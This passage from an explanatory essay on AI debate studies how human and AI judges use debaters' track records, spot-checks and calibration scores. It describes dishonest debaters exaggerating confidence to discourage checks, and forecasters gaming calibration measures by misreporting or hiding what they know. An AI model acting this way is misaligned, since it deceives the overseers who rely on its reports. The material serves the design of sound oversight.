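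In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. Participants who got feedback saw the correct answer after every conversation.

Participants got feedback in the first experiment (123 people) but not in the second (128 people). In both, the final question was one that the participant had been very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 people to feedback or no feedback. Its final question was much harder for the advisor to win, because the advisor argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some participants in this experiment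 got only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation. The table shows how often participants adopted the advisor's final answer.

| Final question and form of advice | Advisor's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant unsure, conversation | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Participant unsure, conversation | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
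| Participant sure and correct, conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant sure and correct, conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Participant sure and correct, hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Participant sure and correct, hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Participants who got feedback followed advisors with good records much more than advisors with bad ones, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong advisor even persuaded slightly more people than the always-right one (48% against 38%), though that gap could easily be due to chance.

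Feedback did not protect people completely. In the first experiment, after watching an advisor fail four times in a row, participants still adopted its next answer 61% of the time when they were very unsure of their own. That is clearly above the roughly 40% expected by chance when people are that unsure. When participants were sure of their own answer, they adopted the advisor's 21% of the time, which was not clearly above the 3% or so expected by chance.

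A good record can make an advisor's wrong answer more persuasive. After four correct answers, each confirmed by feedback, the advisor talked 67% of participants out of a correct answer they had been sure of. Without feedback, an advisor with the same record did so only 38% of the time. The feedback was accurate, so participants were reasonable to rely more on the advisor, but Sobel's dishonest advisor exploits the same kind of trust.

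The results with hints suggest that people can use a record without getting to know the advisor. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but when participants got feedback, a good record helped both, with no clear difference in how much. Participants may simply have learned whether the source was reliable. If so, a judge could benefit from seeing the record of a debater it had never met. But the judge would also read that debater's arguments, and in these experiments arguments made the advice considerably more persuasive.

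### Noticing errors without distrusting the advisor

Even without feedback, participants could partly tell the advisor's true answers from its false ones. In the third experiment's first four conversations, when the advisor disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. They often resisted false claims about subjects they felt sure of. Yet they did not trust the always-wrong advisor any less on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers without being sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

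A debate judge who silently rejects a bad argument might likewise go on trusting the debater as much as before. People may need outside confirmation of an error before they treat it as evidence about the speaker. The witness experiments and the debates run by Michael and colleagues both provided that confirmation.

Participants' ratings again didn't match their behaviour. People who had seen the always-wrong advisor fail rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its final answer. Without feedback, participants in the second experiment correctly judged that the always-right advisor made fewer errors than the others, but followed all three about equally. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also notes that feedback can change what people report believing about an AI without changing how much they rely on it. Researchers who test track records should therefore measure the judge's verdicts,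 not only ask whether the judge trusts the debater.

Being right helped the advisors only under narrow conditions. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the advisor's record could not explain the result. They estimated that true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point when participants were 50% confident. Judges will often be that unsure about target questions.

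Judges may not be able to rely on their own confidence for long, either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI's stated confidence averaged 80%. While working with it, participants' average confidence moved closer to that figure, although they were right only about 64% of the time by themselves. Immediate feedback on whether answers were correct weakened this effect. Without feedback, the effect persisted when participants worked alone again. A judge who repeatedly hears a debater claim 99% confidence might become too sure of its own verdicts and see less need to check them.

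### Human advisors with the same record

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared AI advisors with human ones. Everyone got feedback, and the advisor's record was either all correct or half correct. The AI advisor was now GPT-5, and the human advisors were other participants to whom the researchers had assigned a position. Both argued by text chat. Across all five questions, people's final answers matched the AI advisor's 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time.

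On the final question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, and one with a mixed record persuaded 55%. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had noticed the humans' successes, since they estimated similar error rates for human and AI advisors with perfect records. But a perfect record raised only the AI's reliability ratings.

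The human advisors may have hurt their own credibility. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI's messages were also about four times as long and used mathematics much more often. If people discount a good track record when the explanation is poor, they could trust an honest debater too little on a target question, where it may be right but unable to show why.

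These experiments varied how often the advisor was right but not how confident it claimed to be, so they can't show whether people penalise overconfidence in an AI. It is also much easier to notice that an advisor is wrong four times out of four than to notice that a debater's 99% claims come true 80% of the time.

The setup also differed from debate in that there was no opponent to point out the advisor's errors, and participants earned nothing for being accurate. They had only five conversations, whereas people in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence over many trials with feedback.

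### AI models as judges

AI models that act as judges seem to have different weaknesses. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models read a history of their dealings with four other models and had to identify the most reliable one. Most models got this right more than 90% of the time on a broad knowledge test. On harder science questions, the strongest models stayed above 85%, but two small ones scored between 40% and 52.5%, where guessing would get 25%. So a capable AI judge can probably use a track record to tell which debater is more reliable, at least when one is plainly better.

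Language models find it harder to decide when to pay for a check. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models tasks with an unreliable partner and stated all the odds and costs, so that the best choice could be calculated. In 32 scenarios where testing the partner was a waste of money, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Only GPT-5.6 Sol avoided habitually buying needless tests, and it made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of all 324 scenarios.

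Most of the unnecessary tests couldn't have improved any later decision. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected losses by less than 0.05. These models checked too much, while the participants who paid lottery tickets checked the wrong advisors. Overchecking wastes money but makes an exaggerating debater easier to catch. However, Chu and Huang's partners did not try to talk the models out of testing them, and an AI judge that favours assertive wording might test a confident debater less.

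### Checks that the judge does not have to request

If a judge decides which claims to check, a penalty for overconfidence can backfire. The earlier calculation of the penalty needed assumed that a debater's stated confidence didn't affect its chance of being checked. But in the lottery-ticket experiment, participants bought feedback on hesitant advisors 31.6% of the time and on confident ones 12.6% of the time.

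Suppose a judge checks debaters at those rates, and a debater that is right 70% of the time receives a penalty equal to its Brier score whenever the judge checks it.

| Stated confidence | Chance of a check | Expected Brier score if checked | Expected penalty per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31.6% | 0.21 | 0.066 |
| 99% | 12.6% | 0.294 | 0.037 |

Exaggerating now reduces the debater's expected penalty by about 44%, on top of any votes it gains. A larger penalty weight makes this worse, because the debater then avoids more penalty by discouraging checks. In this example, exaggerating reduces the expected penalty whenever claiming 99% instead of 70% reduces the chance of a check by more than about 29%. The students' advisors differed more in confidence than these two debaters do, so a real judge's checking might not vary as much. But a debater trained against such a judge would have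 a reason to find whatever tone discourages checks.

The funder's random draw solves this problem by taking the choice of which answers to check away from the judge, so a debater can't lower its chance of a check by sounding sure. The judge can still ask for extra checks on answers that seem doubtful, but the developer should not count those checks toward the debater's penalty, or the debater will again have an incentive to sound sure.

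The judge should also get the results without having to ask or pay for them. Someone has to pay the laboratory, but if checks use up the judge's own budget or time, the judge will be tempted to skip them for the debaters that sound most certain. A link to a debater's record poses a smaller version of this problem, since the judge has to decide to open it. It would be safer to print the record next to each claim, for example "99% sure; right 60% of the time when this sure".

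## How many checks a judge needs and how judges misread them

Printing a debater's record beside each claim helps only if the record contains enough checks. A debater that says 95% will usually be right whether it is calibrated or somewhat overconfident, so a judge can't tell which it is from a handful of results. Even a judge who reasons perfectly needs about 13 checks to detect a large exaggeration and well over 100 to detect a modest one. People may need many more, because they tend to give each right answer too much credit.

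### The arithmetic for an ideal judge

Suppose a debater claims 95% confidence in each of its answers to a series of spot-checks. The judge thinks it is equally likely to be calibrated, and so right 95% of the time, or overconfident and right only 75% of the time. An overconfident debater would get 25% of these questions wrong and a calibrated one 5%, so each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the debater is overconfident by 0.25/0.05, or 5. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79, so it takes about seven right answers to cancel one wrong one.

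The judge wants odds of 20 to 1 before treating the debater as overconfident. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition: a miss adds 1.61 to the natural logarithm of the odds, and a hit subtracts 0.236. If the debater really is right 75% of the time, the average check adds

0.25 × 1.61 − 0.75 × 0.236 = 0.225

The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, and 3.00/0.225 is about 13 checks. In general, if *p* is the true rate of being right and *q* is the stated confidence, the number of checks is roughly

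ln 20 / [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

| True rate of being right when the debater says 95% | Effect of a miss on the odds | Effect of a hit on the odds | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | × 8 | × 0.63 | 5 |
| 75% | × 5 | × 0.79 | 13 |
| 85% | × 3 | × 0.89 | 43 |
| 90% | × 2 | × 0.95 | 145 |
| 93% | × 1.4 | × 0.98 | about 800 |

Halving the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 20 points to 10 or from 10 to 5, more than triples the number of checks a judge needs to detect it.

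These figures are slightly too low for a judge who checks answers one at a time and stops on reaching 20 to 1. The last miss usually pushes the odds well past 20 to 1, so the average in the 75% case is between 16 and 17 checks. This procedure is called a sequential probability ratio test. Abraham Wald developed it for quality control, and later work showed that a version of it could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered patients, well before he was exposed. The test also protects honest debaters, because a judge who condemns only at 20 to 1 will wrongly condemn at most one calibrated debater in twenty, no matter how many answers the judge checks.

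Clearing an honest debater takes more checks than exposing a dishonest one. Reaching 20 to 1 in favour of calibration takes about 21 checks if the alternative is a debater that is right 75% of the time, and about 179 if the alternative is right 90% of the time.

The research funder described earlier had 100 spot-checks, but only those where the debater claimed about 95% confidence count here. If there were 40 of them, the funder could expect to catch a debater that was right 75% of the time, might catch one that was right 85% of the time, and would probably miss one that was right 90% of the time. The exaggerations that are hardest to detect also mislead the judge least. But a real judge usually needs more checks, because they don't know how overconfident the debater might be and have to consider many possible rates instead of two.

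### Why people give right answers too much credit

Unlike this ideal judge, people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was to have come from each deck. When the decks were nearly alike, the card was very weak evidence, but people reacted as if it were more than twice as strong as it was. When the decks were very different, they reacted as if the card had only about two thirds of its true strength. Basketball fans made the same two errors when predicting the results of games, and prices in sports-betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern.

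Augenblick and colleagues suggest this happens because people know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they treat all evidence as closer to medium strength than it is.

A judge gets weak evidence from a hit and strong evidence from a miss. In the card experiment, when evidence should have changed the logarithm of the odds by *S*, people changed it by about 0.88 × *S*^0.76 on average. The following comparison applies this formula to the debater who says 95%.

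| True rate of being right | Judge | Effect of a miss | Effect of a hit | Checks needed to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Ideal | × 5 | × 0.79 | 13 |
| 75% | Follows the formula | × 3.5 | × 0.75 | 31 |
| 90% | Ideal | × 2 | × 0.95 | 145 |
| 90% | Follows the formula | × 1.9 | × 0.91 | Moves the wrong way |

In the last case, more checks make the judge who follows the formula more wrong. After 145 checks, an ideal judge would put the odds at about 20 to 1 that the debater is overconfident, while the formula judge would put them at about 17 to 1 that the debater is calibrated. The formula judge weighs the misses almost correctly but gives each of the roughly 130 hits nearly twice the credit it should get.

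This calculation applies the formula well beyond the experiment it came from. Participants saw a single card from decks whose contents they knew, so we don't know whether the errors would build up over 145 checks. The formula also comes from decks that mirrored each other, whereas a hit and a miss differ in strength as evidence. People's errors were larger with uneven decks. With the figures for those decks (0.84 and 0.56 in place of 0.88 and 0.76), hits and misses would almost cancel even for the debater that is right 75% of the time, so the judge would learn almost nothing.

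A running total should help. The debater in the last row would have been right about 130 times in 145, compared with the roughly 138 expected if its 95% confidence were calibrated. Together, those two numbers give the judge a single piece of evidence of overconfidence. The judge may react to it too weakly, but will at least trust the debater's confidence less.

### Learning one AI's habits over fifty trials

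People do better when they can learn a particular AI's habits from repeated feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately got feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

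The AI was right half the time in all four versions. In the overconfident version, an answer was more likely to be wrong than right unless the AI's confidence was above about 75%. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
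| Reversed (high confidence signalled error) | 42% | 69% |

At first, participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted only 19%.

The researchers modelled this learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is how far a participant believes the AI regardless of its confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much a change in the AI's confidence changes that belief. If the AI states confidence *c*, the participant believes it is right with probability *v*, where

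log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

When *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, the participant takes the AI's confidence at face value. A lower *b* means the participant is more sceptical of every answer, and a negative *w* means they trust the AI less when it sounds more confident.

After each trial, the participant compares *v* with the outcome, *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both quantities then move in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*:

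new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α*′ × (*g* − *v*) × log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

The learning rates *α* and *α*′ set how quickly each quantity changes, and they can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. A participant with the starting values would estimate a 70% chance that the AI was right when it stated 60% confidence, and an 86% chance when it stated 90%. With the final values, those estimates would be 32% and 99%. So participants learned to distrust the AI's less confident answers while trusting its highly confident ones more than before.

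People learned the most about baseline trust (*b*) from confident errors. In the model, one wrong answer at 90% confidence initially lowers *b* by about 0.40, while a right answer at the same confidence raises it by only about 0.04. This result is more encouraging than that of the card experiment, where people underrated strong evidence.

It also seems to conflict with Stanciu and Fiser's earlier finding that people barely corrected for an advisor's overconfidence, even though they saw each advisor's number of correct answers and average confidence after every 30 trials. But those participants had to track two advisors at once, the exaggeration was modest, and the summaries left them to work out the correction themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so cleanly that an ideal observer would have judged them correctly 97% of the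 time. A debater that is right three times in four when it claims 95% confidence offers no such clean separation.

Participants struggled most with the reversed AI. In that version, 44% failed to learn, compared with under 15% in the other versions. Failing to learn meant judging the AI correctly on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. The non-learners' sensitivity ended near zero, so they had stopped following the AI's confidence but had not learned to read it backwards. Real debaters' confidence is unlikely to be this misleading, though the models in *More Debate, Same Evidence* showed a mild version of this pattern.

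Participants in the experiment saw no arguments and learned each outcome immediately. A judge who reads a persuasive case for each answer and then waits months for laboratory results would probably learn more slowly.

### How long a few confident errors are remembered

In an earlier study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a mostly calibrated AI makes a short run of confident mistakes. Participants judged 60 answers from a simulated AI and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers, and participants learned the truth after each bet.

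One group saw a calibrated AI throughout. Another saw ten calibrated answers, then five wrong ones stated with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more calibrated answers. The second group bet an average of 5 cents instead of 7 and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Five answers that were right but stated with low confidence did less damage.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The bets below were made after the errors, and the earnings are totals from the 19th answer onward.

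| Confident errors | Average bet up to the 40th answer | Average bet after the 40th answer | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

One error had no statistically clear effect on participants' bets, which helps calibrated debaters, since they will also sometimes be confident and wrong. After three or more errors, participants bet less, and 20 or more calibrated answers barely restored their bets. Much of the initial distrust was justified, because an AI that was right 85% of the time when it stated 85% confidence would get five such answers in a row wrong only about once in 13,000 tries. But the AI was calibrated again after the errors, so participants who stayed wary gave up money they could have won.

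The distrust also spread between topics. When the errors were confined to either mathematics or trivia, bets fell on both topics, but further on the one with the errors. A judge could therefore trust a debater less in one subject because of its failures in another, even if those failures are irrelevant.

Slow recovery matters most if developers keep updating a debater. A judge who remembers an old version's confident mistakes may go on discounting a new version that no longer makes them. Starting a new record for each version, as suggested earlier, won't make the judge forget those mistakes.

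### Checking claims inside one debate

Instead of compiling a record, a judge might check a few claims in the current debate. In theory, very few checks are enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate about the result of a long computation. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with *m* steps, the judge has to read log₂ *m* + 3 bits (0s or 1s). With about a million steps, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step the opponent pointed to and 3 give that step's two inputs and its output.

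This works because a wrong final answer requires at least one wrong step, and the opponent has an incentive to find it. It also depends on the judge checking that step correctly. When judges choose what to check and their checks are unreliable, a few checks can be worse than none.

An independent researcher found this in a small experiment in April 2026. The debaters were two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, and both had read a page-long description of a fictional continent. One argued for the right answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong one. The judge had not read the description, but could ask another copy of the model, the "oracle", whether the text supported a claim. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

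| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The figure for 20 checks comes from 39 debates, and each of the others comes from 318. Zero wrong verdicts in 39 debates is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so it doesn't establish that 20 checks are better than none. The rise from 1.9% to 9.4% is much better supported, because it is a rise from 6 wrong verdicts to 30.

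About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from checks that wrongly undermined the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The oracle should have replied that the text didn't address the point, but it answered no, which made an essentially true claim look false.

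The smaller judge had a different weakness. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a sign that the debater's whole argument was better. In the funder's case, a debater could correctly state how many mice an experiment used, which might have little bearing on whether the finding will hold up.

One confirmed claim should count for little, as the arithmetic from the start of this section shows. Suppose 95% of an honest debater's factual claims are true, and 90% of a dishonest one's. Confirming one claim multiplies the odds that its speaker is dishonest by only 0.95, while refuting one doubles them. But if the oracle rejects one true claim in ten, a refutation multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. A judge who takes every check at face value will overreact to both confirmations and refutations.

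A proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding, is to repeat the experiment with a better oracle and stronger models. It says that judges' accuracy fell with a few checks and recovered with more, but that the experiment's design may have caused the failures. The design probably does explain the over-literal checks, at least in part. Judges' confusion of true statements with relevant ones seems less likely to disappear, since people make the same mistake.

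Checks worked better where the opponent picked out a decisive claim. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a programming problem in which a solution failed to reject some impossible inputs. The judge tested the solution on the supplied examples and accepted it. When a critic named a lower bound that the solution ignored, the judge worked out the bound for itself, tried a small case on which the solution failed, and changed its verdict.

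Another judge dismissed an equally good criticism. The critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, but credited the program with a special rule for zero that it didn't contain. In that pairing of models, criticism partly replaced the judge's own checking. Elasky and colleagues found signs of real checking behind 67% of the judge's correct verdicts when it saw only the proposed answer, but behind 16% when it also saw a critic's opening statement.

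People's own research can also mislead them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Which mistakes carry over to a track record

Checking a claim in the current debate gives the judge evidence about that claim and, indirectly, about the disputed answer. A track record is evidence about the debater, so it can help even when the judge can't check any important claim.

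Checking answers too literally should do less damage to a track record than to a single debate. On a spot-check, the debater commits to a complete answer, so a stray phrase such as "without dispute" can't mislead the judge. One wrongly marked answer is also only one entry among many, but in a debate with one or two checks it can decide the verdict. Answer keys can still contain errors, which do more harm if they always fall on the same kind of question.

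Judges give trust to debaters who state irrelevant truths, and they make almost the same mistake with spot-checks, because every spot-check concerns a question other than the one the judge needs answered. If the spot-checks are so easy that even an overconfident debater gets 95% of them right, a correct answer is no evidence of calibration, but a judge who sees many correct answers in a row may still be impressed.

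Mixing easy questions with hard ones also makes overconfidence harder to detect. Suppose half the spot-checks are easy and half are hard. The debater states 95% confidence on every question but is right on 95% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones. It is right on 85% overall, so a judge who pools the results needs about 43 checks to detect the overconfidence. Scoring the hard questions separately reduces that to about 27 checks, about 13 of them hard.

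A judge's general trust in a debater can also override what the debater says about a particular question. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 cases with a simulated AI that gave a calibrated confidence for each answer. After each case, they learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When they disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if their trust was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

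Trust was not randomly assigned in that comparison, so something else may explain part of the difference. But if the same pattern held in a debate, it would hurt an honest debater that had built up a good record and then said it was only 60% sure. The judge might treat that answer as nearly certain because of the debater's earlier successes, and so make no use of the doubt it had admitted.

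## How to score a debater's record, and how scores can be gamed

A judge can't reread hundreds of old claims during a debate, so a program has to reduce the record to a few scores. If developers also train debaters on those scores, a debater will learn to do whatever improves its own. Some popular measures of calibration improve when a debater misstates its confidence.

### What calibration leaves out

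A debater can be perfectly calibrated without helping the judge if it gives the base rate every time, such as 50% on a set of two-way questions. If 60% of laboratory findings hold up, a debater can say 60% about every finding and be calibrated, but its answers won't help the judge tell which findings are more likely to hold up.

The Brier score exposes this because it measures more than calibration. After grouping a debater's claims by stated probability, we can split the score into three parts:

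Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true, averaged over all claims. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of all claims that came true, again averaged over all claims. It is high when the debater separates likely claims from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, and it depends only on the questions.

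Suppose six of ten findings hold up, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Three debaters state the probability that each finding will hold up. The constant debater says 60% every time. The careful debater says 90% about five findings, of which four hold up, and 30% about the other five, of which two hold up. The exaggerator sorts the findings the same way but says 99% and 1%.

| Debater | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
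|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Careful | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Exaggerator | 0.094 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.294 |

The careful debater's stated confidence is off by 10 points in both groups (90% against an actual 80%, and 30% against an actual 40%), which gives a calibration error of 0.1², or 0.01. The actual rate in each group differs from the base rate by 20 points, which gives a resolution of 0.2², or 0.04. The exaggerator has the same resolution, but its calibration error is larger than its resolution, so it scores worse than the constant debater.

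A judge can still recover what the exaggerator knows by reading its 99% as 80% and its 1% as 40%. This removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.20. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, proved that a similar correction works while the record is still growing. The program replaces each stated probability with the share of that debater's earlier claims at the same probability that came true. Over a long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as the calibration error, whatever pattern the outcomes follow. The debater has to use the same figures repeatedly for this to work, so the program should allow only a limited set.

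The split also depends on how the program records outcomes, though the Brier score itself does not. If the program records whether the debater's chosen answer was right, the base rate is the debater's own accuracy, so uncertainty differs between debaters. If it records whether the finding held up, two debaters who face the same questions have the same uncertainty, and any difference in their Brier scores comes from calibration and resolution.

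### Expected calibration error

AI researchers often report expected calibration error, which uses the plain gap instead of the squared one. If a debater makes *T* claims, states probability *p* on *n*ₚ of them, and a share *f*ₚ of those come true, the error is

ECE = Σ (*n*ₚ/*T*) × |*f*ₚ − *p*|

where the sum runs over every probability the debater used. The constant debater scores 0, the careful one 0.10 and the exaggerator 0.29, so this measure ranks the least informative debater first.

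Calibration error can also penalise honesty heavily. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a forecaster who knows the true probability of each event, with the probabilities spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the same figure almost never appears twice. Grouping claims by stated probability therefore leaves one claim in almost every group, and the share of true claims in such a group is either 0 or 1. The expected error is about 0.48. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an expected error of only about 0.04 over 100 events.

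Researchers usually group claims into wider bands, such as 60% to 70%, which lowers the measured error of honest forecasters. But Hartline and colleagues showed that the incentive to misreport remains. Under this measure and the other standard calibration measures they examined, replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

Expected calibration error is still useful for describing a debater that was never rewarded for lowering it, and Damani and colleagues used it this way.

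A debater can also game the measure if it learns each result before making its next claim. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes questions that arrive in groups of three: a coin flip, a claim the forecaster knows is false, and a claim it knows is true. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 groups, the coin probably won't land heads exactly 50 times, so the 50% claims will look slightly miscalibrated.

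A dishonest forecaster can bring its calibration error to zero by hiding what it knows about one question in three. When the coin lands heads, it also says 50% about the claim it knows is false, and when the coin lands tails, it says 50% about the claim it knows is true. Exactly half of its 50% claims then come true, but its Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

The research funder's protocol prevents this repair because each debater commits to all 1,000 probabilities before the laboratory repeats any experiment. If a developer released results in instalments, the repair would be possible again.

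### Calibration measures that honest reporting optimises

Researchers call a calibration measure truthful if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly, as they do under a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't measure only calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25 however long the record gets. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a truthful measure that approaches zero for calibrated forecasters and stays well above zero for miscalibrated ones. No existing measure they examined met all three conditions.

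Hartline and colleagues found one that does, provided that the forecaster makes all its claims before learning any results. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, and a program can calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff between 0% and 100%, and separate the claims below it from the rest.
2. In each part, add up the stated probabilities, subtract the number of claims that came true, and square the result.
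3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the total number of claims.
4. Average the answer over all possible cutoffs.

The important change is that, unlike the usual squared version of calibration error, this measure doesn't divide each group's result by the group's size. With that division, each group adds its own share of bad luck to the score, so a forecaster looks better by using fewer distinct figures. Without it, the expected contribution of luck is the same however many groups there are, and a forecaster gains nothing by merging them.

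In the ten-finding example, the constant debater scores 0, the careful one 0.003 and the exaggerator 0.046. The constant debater still comes first, because the 60% it always gives happened to match this set of findings exactly. An honest debater does better only on average, over questions drawn at random, and the margin can be small. With 100 events whose probabilities lie between one third and two thirds, an honest forecaster's expected score is 0.0024, compared with 0.0025 for one who always says 50%.

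When results arrive one at a time, a forecaster can adjust its confidence in later claims to offset earlier bad luck. Haghtalab and colleagues make this harder by averaging the calibration error over random subsets of the claims. A later claim can't fully offset an earlier error, because many subsets contain one and not the other. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest error any strategy could achieve.

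Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no such measure can be exactly truthful when results arrive one at a time. Suppose a forecaster judges ten claims that a fair coin will land heads, then ten claims it knows are true. About once in a thousand tries, all ten flips land tails. If the forecaster is honest, its record then shows ten 50% claims that all failed and ten 100% claims that all came true. If it instead says 50% for the claims it knows are true, half of its 50% claims come true and it looks perfectly calibrated. By doing this only when all ten flips land tails, it slightly improves its expected score. This example assumes that the order of the claims doesn't affect the measure, but the full proof doesn't.

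The loophole hardly matters in practice. Gokul and colleagues also constructed measures under which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows, partly by adding a small Brier term to the calibration error.

Combining scores that each reward honesty can also produce one that doesn't. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) discusses an example called U-calibration, which takes the worst result over all proper scoring rules, each of which rewards honesty by itself. A developer who penalises a debater according to whichever of several scores looks worst could make the same mistake.

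The ordinary Brier score is probably best for training, since it rewards both honesty and knowledge. The newer measures are more useful for showing a judge how much of a debater's Brier score comes from miscalibration.

### How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing even the base rate. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can, by choosing some forecasts at random, make its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as it likes in the long run, whatever the weather does.

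They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which controls the weather. If the forecaster's method involves no chance, Nature can work out each forecast in advance. It can make rain fall whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. Randomising prevents this because Nature can't predict which figure the forecaster will choose.

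A later method called forecast hedging shows why randomising is enough. Suppose it has rained on 54 of the 100 days when the forecaster said 50%, and on 57 of the 100 days when it said 60%. The 50% forecasts have been too low and the 60% forecasts too high. If it rains tomorrow, saying 50% will worsen the record at 50%, while saying 60% will improve the record at 60%. A dry day would do the reverse. If the forecaster picks 50% with probability 3/7 and 60% with probability 4/7, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel, whether or not it rains.

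The forecaster can always find such a pair of neighbouring figures, unless one figure already fits perfectly. Forecasts of 0% can never be too high and forecasts of 100% can never be too low, so somewhere between them the errors must change direction. Spacing the figures more finely reduces the remaining error.

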